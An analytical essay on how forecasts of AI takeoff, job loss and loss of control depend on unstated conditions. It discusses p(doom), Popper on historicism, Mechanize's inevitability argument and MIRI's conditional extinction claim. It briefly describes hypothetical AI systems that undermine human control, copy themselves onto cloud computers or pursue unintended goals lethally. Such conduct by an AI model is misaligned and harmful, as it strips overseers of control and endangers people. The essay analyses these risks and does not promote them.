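# Conditional and unconditional claims in forecasts of AI takeoff, job loss and loss of control

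## What makes a forecast conditional or unconditional

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) often reach the public as a single number, such as a 20% chance of catastrophe, or a flat statement, such as that most paid work will end. Many of these forecasts depend on an unstated condition. A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome if a stated condition holds, for instance if governments pass no new laws. An unconditional forecast gives the probability without assuming such a condition. However, people use "unconditional" in two different senses, and some disagreements about AI risk come from confusing them.

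### The outcomes and the numbers

Much AI forecasting concerns takeoff, the period when AI progress speeds up sharply, usually because AI systems do the research that improves AI. In the *International AI Safety Report*, a government-commissioned survey of the evidence, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) thought it plausible that progress up to 2030 would slow down, keep its pace or accelerate dramatically. They gave AI's contribution to AI research as a possible cause of acceleration.

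Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and that regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. Bengio and colleagues say this would happen only if AI systems could undermine human control, had a propensity to do so, and were deployed where they had the opportunity. In deploying a system, people decide whether it may run code, move money or reach cloud computers on which it could copy itself. A forecast of loss of control is therefore partly a forecast of what people will do. The same is true of forecasts about jobs, because the effects depend on how fast firms adopt AI and how institutions respond.

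The informal term p(doom) means a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. Even when no condition is attached, people use it for different outcomes. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, whose figures appear in *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano’s Doom Model*, gave 22% for an AI takeover, 11% for most humans dying because of one, and 46% for humanity having irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. Any of the three could be called his p(doom). Time horizons also vary. The philosopher Toby Ord's estimates run to the end of the century, while the podcaster Lex Fridman, according to Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024), apparently means the chance that AI kills everyone at any point in the indefinite future.

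All these numbers are degrees of belief. *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be* (Hájek 2003) describes one standard interpretation, taken from the statistician Bruno de Finetti, in which a person's probability for an event is the price they consider fair for a bet that pays one unit if the event occurs. Someone with a probability of 20% would consider 20 cents a fair price for a bet that pays a dollar. This interpretation is harder to apply to human extinction, because no one would be left to collect the bet. Degrees of belief about AI catastrophe can't be based on a count of past cases, and they don't need to be. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn 2026) notes that there is little empirical evidence and that experts often offer their best guesses instead.

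Critics see the lack of similar past events as a serious weakness in estimates of AI catastrophe. Insurers can price a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, but *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that AI catastrophe has no such reference class, though it grants that this is a matter of degree. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* adds that good forecasters earn their reputations on short-range questions with a history of similar events, so a good record on elections doesn't show whether a forecaster's p(doom) is reliable. These are reasons to give all such numbers less weight, but readers still need to know what each number estimates, because a rough guess misleads more when it is mistaken for a guess about something else.

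### One forecaster, three figures

The conditional probability of A given B, which mathematicians write P(A | B), is the probability of A on the supposition that B holds. The usual formula is

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided P(B) is greater than zero.

An invented example shows how conditional and overall figures fit together. Suppose that a forecaster gives a probability of 0.4 to a strong public response to AI risk. If the response comes, she puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.05; if it does not, at 0.30. The law of total probability gives her overall figure. With C for catastrophe and R for the response,

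P(C) = P(C | R) × P(R) + P(C | not R) × P(not R)

= 0.05 × 0.4 + 0.30 × 0.6 = 0.02 + 0.18 = 0.20.

Suppose there are a hundred equally likely futures. In forty of them the public responds strongly, and two of those end in catastrophe. In the other sixty nobody does much, and eighteen do, so twenty of the hundred end in catastrophe.

This forecaster can truthfully report a risk of 30% if she means the risk when nothing is done, or 20% if she means the risk all things considered. She can also say the risk is "at least 5%, whatever we do", provided that a strong response and inaction are the best and worst options available, and that her conditional figures describe the effects of a response, not just what a response would be evidence of. Readers who saw these figures reported on different days could wrongly think she had changed her mind.

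The three reports correspond to three meanings that a claim such as "AI will escape human control" can have.

An *inevitability claim* is a claim that the outcome will happen under every intervention in some range. Its strength depends on the range, so "whatever any one company does" is a much weaker claim than "whatever all governments together do". In the example, no outcome is inevitable. The forecaster has only a floor, which is the probabilistic version of an inevitability claim. To claim inevitability, she would need both of her conditional probabilities to be close to 1.

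The forecaster's 30% is a *default-trajectory forecast*, meaning that it is conditional on things going on as they are. The default trajectory is the course of events she assumes when she says "if nothing changes". She has to spell it out, because the phrase could mean no new laws, no further safety research, or no reaction even to visible disasters.

An *all-things-considered forecast* already averages over what people are expected to do. Her 20% is of this kind. An example with a real "if" folded into it comes from *My AI Opinions*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten: its estimate of how long advanced AI would take to spread gives much of the probability of a gap longer than three years to regulation. The likely response is part of the number. (Forecasters sometimes separate their "inside view", what their own reasoning implies, from the figure they finally settle on. That is another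 distinction, and a final figure in that sense may still assume that nobody responds.)

With a floor of 5%, the forecaster's figures allow anywhere from a zero to a 5% chance that catastrophe is inevitable. An inevitable catastrophe is one that would follow both from acting and from failing to act. The chance of that would be zero if a strong response prevented every catastrophe that inaction would cause but caused a few others, perhaps by pushing the work to more careless developers. Each course would then carry some risk, but there would be no future in which both led to catastrophe. The explainer *What is "p(doom)"?* similarly notes that, although the word "doom" suggests inevitability, the number is the probability that a catastrophe happens, whether or not it is inevitable.

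### Two uses of "unconditional"

In probability theory, an unconditional probability is one with no supposition attached, P(C) rather than P(C | R). The all-things-considered forecast is unconditional in that sense. It still depends heavily on people's behaviour, but the forecaster has averaged over the possibilities instead of assuming one. In ordinary speech, "unconditional" means "no matter what", as in an unconditional promise. An inevitability claim is unconditional in this second sense. Neither kind of claim contains the word "if", so a listener cannot tell them apart from the sentence alone.

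Anyone who takes the forecaster's 20% to mean "20% no matter what" will conclude that policy makes no difference, even though she estimates that a strong response cuts the risk from 30% to 5%. A commenter on King's post wrote that p(doom) creates a sense of futility because it isn't conditioned on what anyone does about AI. It is treated as if it were fixed like Planck's constant, he argued, when it could go up or down dramatically with human behaviour.

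The opposite mistake gets less attention. A minister might hear an unconditional forecast of 20% and take it for the risk if nothing is done. If the minister has also heard that a strong response divides the risk by six, they will expect the response to bring it down to about 3%. But the 20% already included a 40% chance of the response, so the minister has counted part of its benefit twice. The risk is 30% without the response and 5% with it.

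A single overall figure also conceals where people disagree. The table keeps the forecaster of the example and adds two others.

| Forecaster | Chance of strong response | Catastrophe with it | Catastrophe without it | All things considered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40% | 5% | 30% | 20% |
| Trusts governments to act | 90% | 5% | 30% | 7.5% |
| Thinks a response useless | 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

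The forecaster who trusts governments agrees with the original forecaster about everything to do with AI and differs only over politics, yet their headline numbers are far apart. The forecaster who thinks a government response would be useless reports the same 20% as the original forecaster but would give a government the opposite advice. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning that AI may cause human extinction, asked people to stop trading p(doom)s partly because of this second problem. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces a thread in which he wrote that people with the same numbers may have wildly different models. He wanted "action-conditional doom", and suggested asking people for the minimum policy they think would prevent extinction.

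Readers of the thread objected that his question didn't specify whose policy he meant, and that "prevent" treats the outcome as all or nothing when it is a matter of more or less risk. One of them thought it would be crazy never to give a bottom-line estimate. That seems right, because a person deciding whether to worry, or how much to save for retirement, can use the averaged figure, though a government choosing a policy needs the conditional ones. A forecaster can give both. The post recommends at least separating the risk of building superintelligence soon "under present conditions using present techniques" from the risk all things considered, since how hard the problem is and how competently humanity will handle it are different questions. But a commenter pointed out that developers will build superintelligence with whatever techniques they have by then, so the figure for present techniques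 may overstate the risk on the world's current path.

Nobody in this debate has counted how often forecasters leave the condition out. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* attributes at least some of the very wide spread in AI risk estimates to people assuming different scenarios without saying so, with some expecting heavy spending on safety or strict regulation and others not. A reader replied that many predictions that look unconditional are best read as default-trajectory ones. If so, some published estimates of 20% are default-trajectory figures, like the 30% in the example, and averaging them with all-things-considered figures produces a number that is neither kind of forecast.

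### Evidence is not a condition

Arguably, no forecast is unconditional. Hájek points out that even the probability of one half for a coin landing heads depends on tacit assumptions about the coin, the toss and the surroundings, and in fact on all the evidence available to the person assigning it. He quotes de Finetti, who held that every evaluation of probability is conditional on the information a person has at the time.

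A forecast's dependence on evidence is different from the "if" in a conditional forecast. The forecaster already accepts her evidence, whereas she supposes a condition for the sake of the question, whether or not she believes it. Her all-things-considered forecast, P(C | K), and her default-trajectory forecast, P(C | K and not R), both depend on her evidence, K, but only the second adds a condition. Either figure may change when she learns something new. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, for example, revises an estimate of 3.38% from just over a year earlier. But she can switch from "if governments act" to "if they don't" without learning anything new.

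A forecaster can mistake a conditional forecast for an unconditional one by treating an assumption as evidence. If she has watched governments do little about AI, she may treat "governments will do little" as a known fact. She then computes P(C | K and not R), gets 30%, and reports it as her unconditional forecast. An observer can sometimes catch this mistake by asking how likely she thinks C would be if governments did act. If her answer is well below 30%, and she accepts that governments might act, then 30% cannot be her unconditional forecast.

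She may instead have no opinion about whether they will, and she can still make a forecast. The ratio formula seems to require a value for P(R), and many textbooks treat it as the definition of conditional probability. Hájek argues that it is only a constraint, which applies when a person has all the probabilities in the formula. Someone can be quite sure that the ground in Moscow is wet if it is raining there, without having any view on the weather in Moscow. *Conditional Probabilities*, Easwaran's survey of the subject, reports this as an unresolved dispute, with Hájek as perhaps the most prominent dissenter from the older view. In practice, an expert on AI technology may offer 5% and 30% and decline to guess at politics. Her forecasts then imply only that the overall risk lies somewhere between the two.

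### "If" without probability

A conditional forecast can be mistaken for what logicians call a *material conditional*, a statement of the form "if A then B" that counts as true whenever A is false or B is true. Read this way, "if there is no strong response, there will be a catastrophe" is true in all forty of the imagined futures with a strong response, because the condition is false there, and in the eighteen without one where catastrophe follows. The statement's probability is therefore 58%, while the conditional probability of catastrophe given no strong response is 30%.

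Worse, the figure rises as the response becomes more likely. For the forecaster who trusts governments to act, the material conditional has a probability of 93%, although her estimate of the danger without a response is the same 30%. The contrary statement, "if there is no strong response, there will be no catastrophe", is also true in the same forty futures, so both statements are true whenever governments act.

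People who warn of AI catastrophe mean more than that. Hájek cites a widely accepted thesis, which he thinks sounds right, that a person is entitled to assert an ordinary "if" sentence to the degree that the second part is probable given the first. By that standard, the forecaster in the example isn't entitled to say flatly that catastrophe will come if nothing is done, because she thinks that even then it probably won't. She can say that inaction makes the risk six times what it would be with a strong response.

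## Can an outcome be forecast whatever people do?

A forecaster who claims that an outcome is inevitable has to know what would follow from the courses of action people don't take as well as from the one they do. Long before AI forecasts existed, philosophers argued about whether anyone could know this about a whole society. Their usual example was Karl Marx's forecast that capitalism would collapse and give way to socialism.

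### Popper's argument

The philosopher of science Karl Popper thought nobody could know that an outcome will happen whatever people do. In a 1948 address, "Prediction and Prophecy in the Social Sciences", reprinted in *Conjectures and Refutations* (1962), he argued against what he called *historicism*, the doctrine that social scientists should predict the course of history, as astronomers predict eclipses, and that politicians should adapt to what is coming. On this view, politics can only ease what Marx called the "birthpangs" of events that will happen anyway.

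Popper began with the predictions scientists ordinarily make, which are conditional. A physicist can say that a boiler will explode under certain physical conditions. An economist can say that a black market will develop if goods are scarce, the government controls prices and the authorities don't punish illegal trading effectively. Neither is predicting that those conditions will occur.

A scientist who finds that the conditions of a conditional prediction hold can predict the outcome unconditionally. For example, a doctor who has diagnosed scarlet fever can tell the patient that a rash is coming. Logicians call this inference, from "if X, then Y" and X to Y, *modus ponens*. Popper had no objection to unconditional predictions that scientists reach this way. He objected that historicists don't and can't reach theirs this way, because over long periods the method works only for systems that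 are "well-isolated, stationary, and recurrent". The solar system is one example. Empty space protects it from interference and its motions repeat, so an astronomer who knows the conditions today also knows roughly what they will be for centuries ahead. Popper thought the method fails for society because the most striking developments in history do not repeat and scientific discoveries keep creating situations without precedent.

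Popper added a shorter argument in the 1957 preface to his book *The Poverty of Historicism*. As McDonough (2021) presents it in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, the argument starts from two premises. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences history, and nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods. It concludes that nobody can predict the future course of history, so a theoretical history comparable to theoretical physics is impossible and historicism fails. McDonough's example is Thomas Malthus, who forecast mass starvation from the population trends and farming knowledge of his day. Malthus could not have foreseen how much more food later farmers would learn to grow.

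### Testing the premises

Scientific predictions are usually conditional, and AI forecasts fit this pattern well. For example, Bengio and colleagues' account of loss of control is a list of conditions.

Popper's requirements for long-range prediction are too strict as he stated them. In 1993 astronomers discovered the comet Shoemaker–Levy 9 and soon predicted correctly that it would hit Jupiter in July 1994. That collision was a single event in a system that would never return to the same state, so recurrence can't be essential. A forecaster also doesn't always need to follow a system step by step. Anyone can predict that an ice cube in a hot drink will melt, though nobody could say where each molecule will go. But the ice cube melts only if nobody takes it out. Isolation is still required, and it is the requirement that societies most obviously fail to meet, because the people in them can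 act on whatever is happening.

Few people now defend the idea that societies follow laws as planets do. The blog post *Revisiting Popper* (2009) calls Popper's general point "certainly correct": sociology and economics have no general theories that can predict large historical change. However, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, the philosopher Hudelson argued in 1980 that Popper had failed to show that laws of social development don't exist or can't be known. That seems a fair criticism of Popper's proof, but anyone who claims that an outcome is inevitable needs an actual law, not just the possibility of one.

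Forecasters usually work from trends. In a passage from *The Poverty of Historicism* quoted in Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism*, Popper accused historicists of treating trends as if they were laws. A trend lasts only as long as the conditions behind it. Marx saw a trend towards the accumulation of means of production, but Popper thought it was unlikely to continue in a population that was shrinking fast. To find out what a trend depends on, a forecaster has to keep imagining circumstances in which it would stop. Popper thought historicists couldn't do this, a failing he called a "poverty of imagination". The growth of the computing power used to train AI is a trend in his sense. It depends on money, chips, electricity and permission to build, and governments and investors can withhold some of these.

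The premise about future knowledge is the most vulnerable. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper made it true by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later and don't know now, then nobody has it now, but it doesn't follow that there is much of it or that it will matter. Similarly, a teacher can't conclude that a class will fail some exam questions just because nobody can answer a question they can't answer. The article accepts that unforeseen discoveries will probably shape history, but argues that Popper couldn't establish this by logic.

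People can also foresee an invention without knowing how it will work, as Mises Wire says some did with television at the start of the twentieth century. AI takeoff is a growth of knowledge, so Popper's argument applies to anyone who claims to know which discoveries AI systems will make and in what order. It has less force against someone who predicts that AI will outperform human researchers but doesn't say how.

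In his 1957 preface, quoted in *Can we predict the future course of history?*, Popper says he has ruled out predicting historical developments only so far as new knowledge might affect them. For example, a discovery Malthus couldn't have anticipated removed the danger he had forecast. A forecast that AI will escape control could fail in the same way if someone finds a way to make such systems safe. Someone may also find a way to make them dangerous sooner, so the growth of knowledge is a reason for less confidence in either direction.

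### Probabilities instead of prophecies

Popper's historicist claims to know what will happen. Someone who gives a probability of 20% makes a weaker claim and can support it with less. Suppose that the doctor in Popper's example is only 70% sure of the diagnosis, and thinks that a rash will follow in 90% of cases if it is scarlet fever and in 10% if it isn't. The law of total probability then gives

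P(rash) = 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.63 + 0.03 = 0.66.

The doctor reaches a forecast with no "if" in it without establishing that the condition holds. Modus ponens is the special case in which the diagnosis and the rule are both certain. An all-things-considered forecast of AI catastrophe has the same structure, with public responses in place of diagnoses. It doesn't require a law of history, or a society that is isolated or repeats itself. *Predictions* (2009), from the same blog as *Revisiting Popper*, takes roughly this view. It defends predictions of limited social outcomes, stated as ranges of possibilities with probabilities, but rejects forecasts of the total state of a society.

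Popper would not have accepted this reply. In the preface to *Conjectures and Refutations* he denies that anyone can establish a theory even as probable, in the mathematical sense. His objection has less force if a probability is a degree of belief, since a person can hold one without deriving it from a theory. But such a probability is only as credible as the judgement of the person who gives it.

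His remark about poverty of imagination also applies to probabilities. Suppose a forecaster has thought of responses to AI that together account for 90% of the likely futures, and the average risk of catastrophe across them is 20%. Those futures contribute 18 percentage points to her total. She knows nothing about the remaining 10%, so her total could be anywhere from 18%, if none of them end in catastrophe, to 28%, if all of them do. That range is uncomfortably wide, but it is still a forecast. A forecaster who says catastrophe is certain whatever anyone does has to claim that it would follow in practically all the futures he hasn't thought of, including any in which people do something nobody has yet proposed.

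### The case that the course of AI is fixed

Some people accept that burden, at least for the arrival of the technology. The boldest recent statement is *The future of AI is already written*, by Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), three founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. They argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order "regardless of what choices we make now". They compare civilisation to a stream running down into a valley, where barriers can only delay the water a little. They believe AI systems will replace human workers completely, and that the only real choice is whether to hasten these systems or wait for someone else to build them. Popper's description of historicist politics fits this view rather well, although the three founders welcome the outcome they predict.

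Their evidence comes mainly from the history of invention. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany developed the jet engine separately in the 1930s. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray took nearly identical telephone designs to the patent office. The sociologist Robert K. Merton thought that such independent discoveries were the normal pattern in science, and that it was discoveries made only once that needed explaining. Barnett and colleagues conclude that an invention follows quickly once its prerequisites exist. They estimate that enough computing power to train OpenAI's language model GPT-4 first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained the model in 2022.

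They find the same pattern in whole societies. When Hernán Cortés reached the Aztecs in 1519, the two civilisations had been separated for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigated farmland, cities laid out on grids, money, tax officials and standing armies. The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2010) had already drawn the same conclusion from simultaneous invention. He argued that if inventions converge as species do, a rerun of history should produce much the same inventions in much the same order.

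Barnett and colleagues also argue that competition will force adoption. Since machines could in principle do any task, a country that refuses advanced AI will fall far behind the others. Within a country, firms that use autonomous systems will beat firms that only give their workers better tools. For example, a person with a vacuum cleaner can clean one room at a time, whereas a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody present.

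The history of invention supports one kind of inevitability claim, that an outcome may not depend on any single inventor. If Bell had given up, the world would still have had the telephone, because Gray had one. But nobody was trying to stop the telephone, so its history can't show what would have happened if most governments had tried. The evidence also suffers from selection bias, because historians can list devices that two people invented at once, but devices that people could have built and never did leave no patents to compare. Even the Aztec case is less clear than it looks, since the peoples of ancient Mexico put wheels on small figurines but, as far as archaeologists can tell, never used them for transport.

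An invented case shows how much turns on who is supposed to hold back. Suppose that ten companies could each build a fully autonomous AI worker in the next decade, that each has an even chance of doing so, and that their chances are independent. The probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or about 99.9%. If one company withdraws, it is still 99.8%. If five withdraw, it is 97%. If nine withdraw it falls to 50%, and if all ten do it is zero. An engineer at one of these companies can truthfully say that her resignation won't change the outcome, and so can an engineer at each of the others. It doesn't follow that the outcome would survive an agreement among all ten. (The sum also assumes that the remaining companies carry on as before. They might speed up to fill the gap, or slow down because they feel less pressure.)

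Another weakness of the argument from competition is that it relies on people's choices. The argument is that governments and managers will adopt AI because it will benefit them. If so, a forecaster can be very confident about what they will do, but the outcome still depends on their doing it. A shopkeeper will almost certainly pick up a hundred-dollar bill from his own floor, but the choice is still his. Barnett and colleagues present an all-things-considered forecast with a high probability as an inevitability claim.

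Determinism would not close the gap either, although they do write that the future course of civilisation is "predetermined". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper rejected the view that prior conditions and the laws of nature completely fix the future. Even if that view is right, and people's choices are fixed along with everything else, different choices would still have led to a different future. An inevitable outcome is one that many different choices would all have led to, and determinism alone doesn't establish that.

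In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to Mechanize, Workshop Labs co-founder Luke Drago rejects what he calls total technological determinism. He thinks people can influence which technologies arrive first, an idea known as differential technological development. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced that idea and also gave the most careful statement of the view that technologies eventually arrive.

### Bostrom's completion conjecture

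Bostrom's *technological completion conjecture*, which he discusses in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, is that humanity will obtain all the important basic capabilities that some possible technology could provide if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease". The conjecture is conditional, though people sometimes cite it as though it meant that whatever can be built will be built. It does not apply if development stops, through a collapse of civilisation or a very thorough prohibition.

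It is also limited to capabilities, so it could be true even if people learned how to build an uncontrollable AI system and never ran one. It gives no date either. In the same book Bostrom discusses what he calls the futility objection, that there is no point in slowing a dangerous line of research because someone else will do the work anyway. He remarks that hardly anyone raises this objection when a government proposes to spend more on research, though it would apply just as well. He thinks it matters a great deal when a technology arrives, who has it, and what other technologies exist by then.

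Barnett and colleagues give no date for full automation either, and they concede that "delaying or regulating" a technology may be possible. This concession is larger than it may seem. Suppose that without restrictions there is a 10% chance each year that someone builds a dangerous system, and that a treaty cuts this to 2%. If the yearly chance never changes, the probability that someone has built the system approaches 100% over time in both cases.

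| | Built within 10 years | Built within 50 years | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty (10% a year) | 65% | 99.5% | 10 years |
| Treaty (2% a year) | 18% | 64% | 50 years |

"It will happen in the end" is true in both rows, but the treaty gives people, on average, four more decades to prepare. If the yearly chance kept falling, because inspectors improved or safer substitutes appeared, the outcome might not be certain even in the long run. An undated claim that something will eventually happen is also very hard to refute, because each year of successful restraint can be counted as another year of delay.

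### Technologies that people held back

Katja Grace, a researcher at the forecasting group AI Impacts, argued against fatalism in her 2022 essay "Let's think about slowing down AI". She had noticed that people worried about AI often dismissed slowing it as hopeless or extreme. She responded partly by listing technologies that societies have slowed or abandoned even though some people wanted them, including nuclear power, genetically modified food, geoengineering, human cloning and human genetic modification. Much of this happened without a world government or any formal agreement between rival countries. For about three decades, American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills several hundred thousand people a year.

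Grace also questioned the description of AI development as an arms race. A race makes sense if the winner gains something. If advanced AI would probably kill everyone, including the people who build it, a country that understood this would have no reason to hurry, even if its rival were hurrying. Whether the incentive to build is overwhelming therefore depends on how dangerous the technology is and whether people believe it is dangerous. Talk of an unavoidable race can affect those beliefs and so help cause the race.

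Barnett and colleagues anticipated some of these cases. They say that nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal, gas and oil could do the same job for nearly the same price, and that human cloning would take decades or centuries to give any country an advantage and has been feasible for only about a generation. They think restraint fails when a technology is irreplaceable and brings benefits quickly, and they consider nuclear weapons, printing, industrial machinery and encryption the real tests. Catholic monarchies censored the press but failed to contain Protestantism. Smugglers took British machine designs abroad despite an export ban. The United States treated strong encryption as a munition in the 1990s and gave up within five years.

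These distinctions are sensible, but each one narrows the claim. It was first about technology in general and is now only about technologies that have no substitute and quickly give their owners a large advantage. There are few past examples of those. In every failed case on the list, one country or group of countries restricted a technology while others were free to carry on. These cases are evidence that a single government can't hold back a useful technology, but they show very little about whether a joint agreement between the main producers could.

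Nuclear weapons are the exception, because many governments did try together to limit them. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have them within a decade or so. Nine countries have them today, and South Africa built some and then dismantled them. International efforts couldn't prevent the weapons from existing, but they probably did limit how many governments had them. Whether a similar limit on AI would be enough depends on the outcome being forecast. If a single uncontrolled system could kill everyone, an agreement that stopped all but nine countries from building one would not be enough. Mass unemployment is different, because it requires firms all over the world to adopt AI, and a country that kept employing people might preserve their jobs even if it became relatively poor.

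Grace's examples also have limits. Geneticists who paused some experiments on recombined DNA in 1974 resumed them under safety guidelines within a couple of years. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons but secretly ran a huge programme in breach of it. A Chinese court jailed He Jiankui for editing the genes of human embryos, but only after the babies had been born. And none of the technologies on her list offered profits as large as those AI companies now expect. Her examples are enough to refute the claim that restraint never works, but they don't show how likely it is to work for AI.

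### "If anyone builds it"

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, makes a conditional claim about human extinction, though it has a reputation for saying that AI will inevitably kill everyone. The title of a 2025 book by two of its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, states the condition: *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "It" is superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at practically every mental task. Yudkowsky and Soares also limit the claim to superintelligence built "using anything remotely like current techniques" and with something like today's understanding of AI.

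MIRI's online essay "The Problem", from the same year, argues that human ability is not a ceiling for AI. It says a superintelligence would very probably pursue goals, and very probably the wrong ones, because developers train these systems without being able to choose precisely which goals they end up with. According to the essay, a system that capable with the wrong goals would be lethal. It ends by arguing that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert the catastrophe.

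MIRI's position combines two of the kinds of claim that the Mechanize essay conflates. MIRI holds that if someone builds superintelligence with present methods, the result will be the same whoever does it. A careful company or a democracy would fail as surely as a careless company or a dictatorship, because none of them knows how to give a system the goals they intend. This is an inevitability claim that covers differences in who the builder is and what they intend. But MIRI thinks that people can choose whether superintelligence is built at all. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty that would put large collections of advanced AI chips under supervision and forbid further work towards superintelligence, with force as a last resort against a state that defied it.

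The wording also protects the claim from Popper's argument about future knowledge. MIRI doesn't have to predict what researchers will discover, because the condition holds their understanding roughly where it is. As a result, the claim doesn't cover a superintelligence built after a real advance in making AI safe. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that such an advance will come in time, but that is a separate forecast about the growth of knowledge, and Popper's argument does apply to it. The conditional claim may also be impossible to disprove. If someone built a superintelligence and everyone survived, a defender could say that the techniques had not been remotely like current ones. MIRI could reduce this risk by specifying in advance which changes in technique would put a system outside the claim.

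The arithmetic helps to locate disagreements with MIRI. Suppose someone thinks there is a 95% chance that everyone dies if superintelligence is built with present methods. Her overall probability that everyone dies must then be at least 0.95 times the probability that it is built that way. Christiano gives an 11% chance of an AI takeover that kills most people. That is compatible with the 95% figure only if he gives less than a 12% chance that anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. If he thinks this is more likely, he must reject MIRI's conditional claim.

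People who take the danger seriously but are less confident than MIRI tend to treat the risk as something they can raise or lower by degrees. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) says that after reading the book he remains far too uncertain to recommend a position. Jacob Tsimerman announced after winning a Fields Medal that he was leaving mathematical research to work on AI safety. Gowers reports that Tsimerman thinks a treaty to slow AI would probably do far more good than better theory from mathematicians. But Gowers calculates that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would exceed eight million, which assumes that extinction isn't inevitable.

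### Which interventions?

All these claims are easier to judge once the people making them say which interventions the outcome is supposed to survive. If those include everything physically possible, nothing about AI is inevitable, since people could stop making computer chips. If they include only what people are actually going to do, anything certain to happen is inevitable, and "inevitable" means no more than "certain". A claim that AI will take most jobs "whatever we do" is uninformative until the speaker says who "we" are and what they might try.

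Defenders of inevitability often reply that the interventions that would work are politically impossible. They may be right, but that is a claim about politics, so the evidence for it would have to come from treaties, elections and the behaviour of governments, not from the history of the telephone. Political feasibility is also usually a matter of degree. If a treaty would prevent the outcome and has a 5% chance of being agreed, the probability of the outcome is at most 95%. A diplomat would then still have a reason to work on the treaty, which would be pointless if the outcome were inevitable.

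Critics also need to specify the range of actions they have in mind. The researcher Saffron Huang complained that *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of AI takeoff, implied inevitability. Settling that complaint requires asking which actions the scenario's outcome was supposed to withstand. Barnett and colleagues at Mechanize claim that people cannot forgo a technology offering quick and overwhelming advantages. To refute this, a critic would need a case in which the main powers could all have had such advantages and still went without them. An example of one country slowing a technology for ten years would refute only the claim that nobody can delay anything, which Barnett and colleagues don't make.

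## Forecasts of what happens if nothing changes

Most people who warn about AI think the world is heading for catastrophe but could still avoid it, so their forecasts are conditional on a default trajectory. "If nothing changes" can't be literally true of AI, because developers keep releasing more capable systems, so a forecaster has to choose which factors to hold constant.

### Four versions of the default

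Under *frozen policy*, governments pass no new laws and sign no new treaties, but companies may still voluntarily spend more on safety, and regulators may use powers they already have. Frozen policy also includes changes that legislators have already scheduled, so it can differ from a continuation of present conditions. For example, the US Congressional Budget Office projects the federal budget on the assumption that current laws stay in force. In 2012 it therefore had to assume that a large set of tax cuts would expire that December, as scheduled. It also published a second projection in which Congress extended the cuts, with much larger deficits.

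*Frozen effort* means that people put the same money, staff and attention into preventing catastrophe as they do today. This assumption is more pessimistic than it sounds, because AI systems keep improving and the same number of safety researchers have more to deal with each year. *Growing effort* means that safety work and regulation keep expanding at the rate of recent years. *Full speed* means that developers build as fast as is technically possible and take no precautions that would slow them down.

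A made-up example illustrates how far apart conditional and unconditional forecasts can be. Suppose the chance of losing control of AI is 1% this year. In each later year, it rises in proportion to AI capability and falls in proportion to safety effort, so doubling both would leave it unchanged.

| Default | AI capability each year | Safety effort each year | Loss of control within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
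| Frozen policy | Doubles | Grows 25%, because only companies add to it | 15% |
| Frozen effort | Doubles | Stays the same | 28% |
| Growing effort | Doubles | Grows 50% | 9% |
| Full speed | Quadruples | Grows 50% | 64% |

Four forecasters could hold these four views and agree completely about how dangerous AI is and how much safety work helps. Each could sincerely say "if nothing changes", yet the highest figure is about seven times the lowest. Real safety work probably doesn't reduce risk in such neat proportion, since one good idea might reduce it more than a thousand extra staff would. The first row also required a guess about what companies would do, as does any forecast that assumes frozen policy, because the law leaves companies so much choice.

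The length of the forecast also matters. In the example, the four defaults give the same risk in the first year and differ most in the fifth. Constant effort becomes a strange assumption over several years, because it requires people to watch AI systems cause serious harm and carry on as before.

### Ord's two bullets

Toby Ord used one of these defaults, frozen effort, to explain what his own estimates left out. In *The Precipice* (2020), he estimated the risk over the next hundred years of an existential catastrophe, which he defines as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He put the risk from all causes at 1 in 6 and the risk from unaligned AI at 1 in 10, which is more than half of the total. His estimates for nuclear war and climate change were about 1 in 1,000 each.

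Ord's risk estimates are all-things-considered forecasts. He wrote that people often estimate future risks by assuming "business as usual", meaning that concern about the risks and the resources devoted to them stay at today's levels. His own figures would have been "substantially higher" on that assumption, but he thought they would mislead readers by overstating the chance that a catastrophe actually happens, since people will probably make substantial efforts to reduce the risks as they grow. In his comparison, humanity was perhaps heading for Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, but he expected people to remove one before it was time to pull the trigger, and there might just be time to remove the other.

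Two bullets in six chambers give a risk of 1 in 3, twice Ord's estimate of 1 in 6. He didn't give a default figure for AI alone, but his numbers imply a rough range. If the response he expected reduced every risk by about the same proportion, his default for AI would be around 20%. If it reduced only the risk from AI, and the risks are independent, the default would be 28%.

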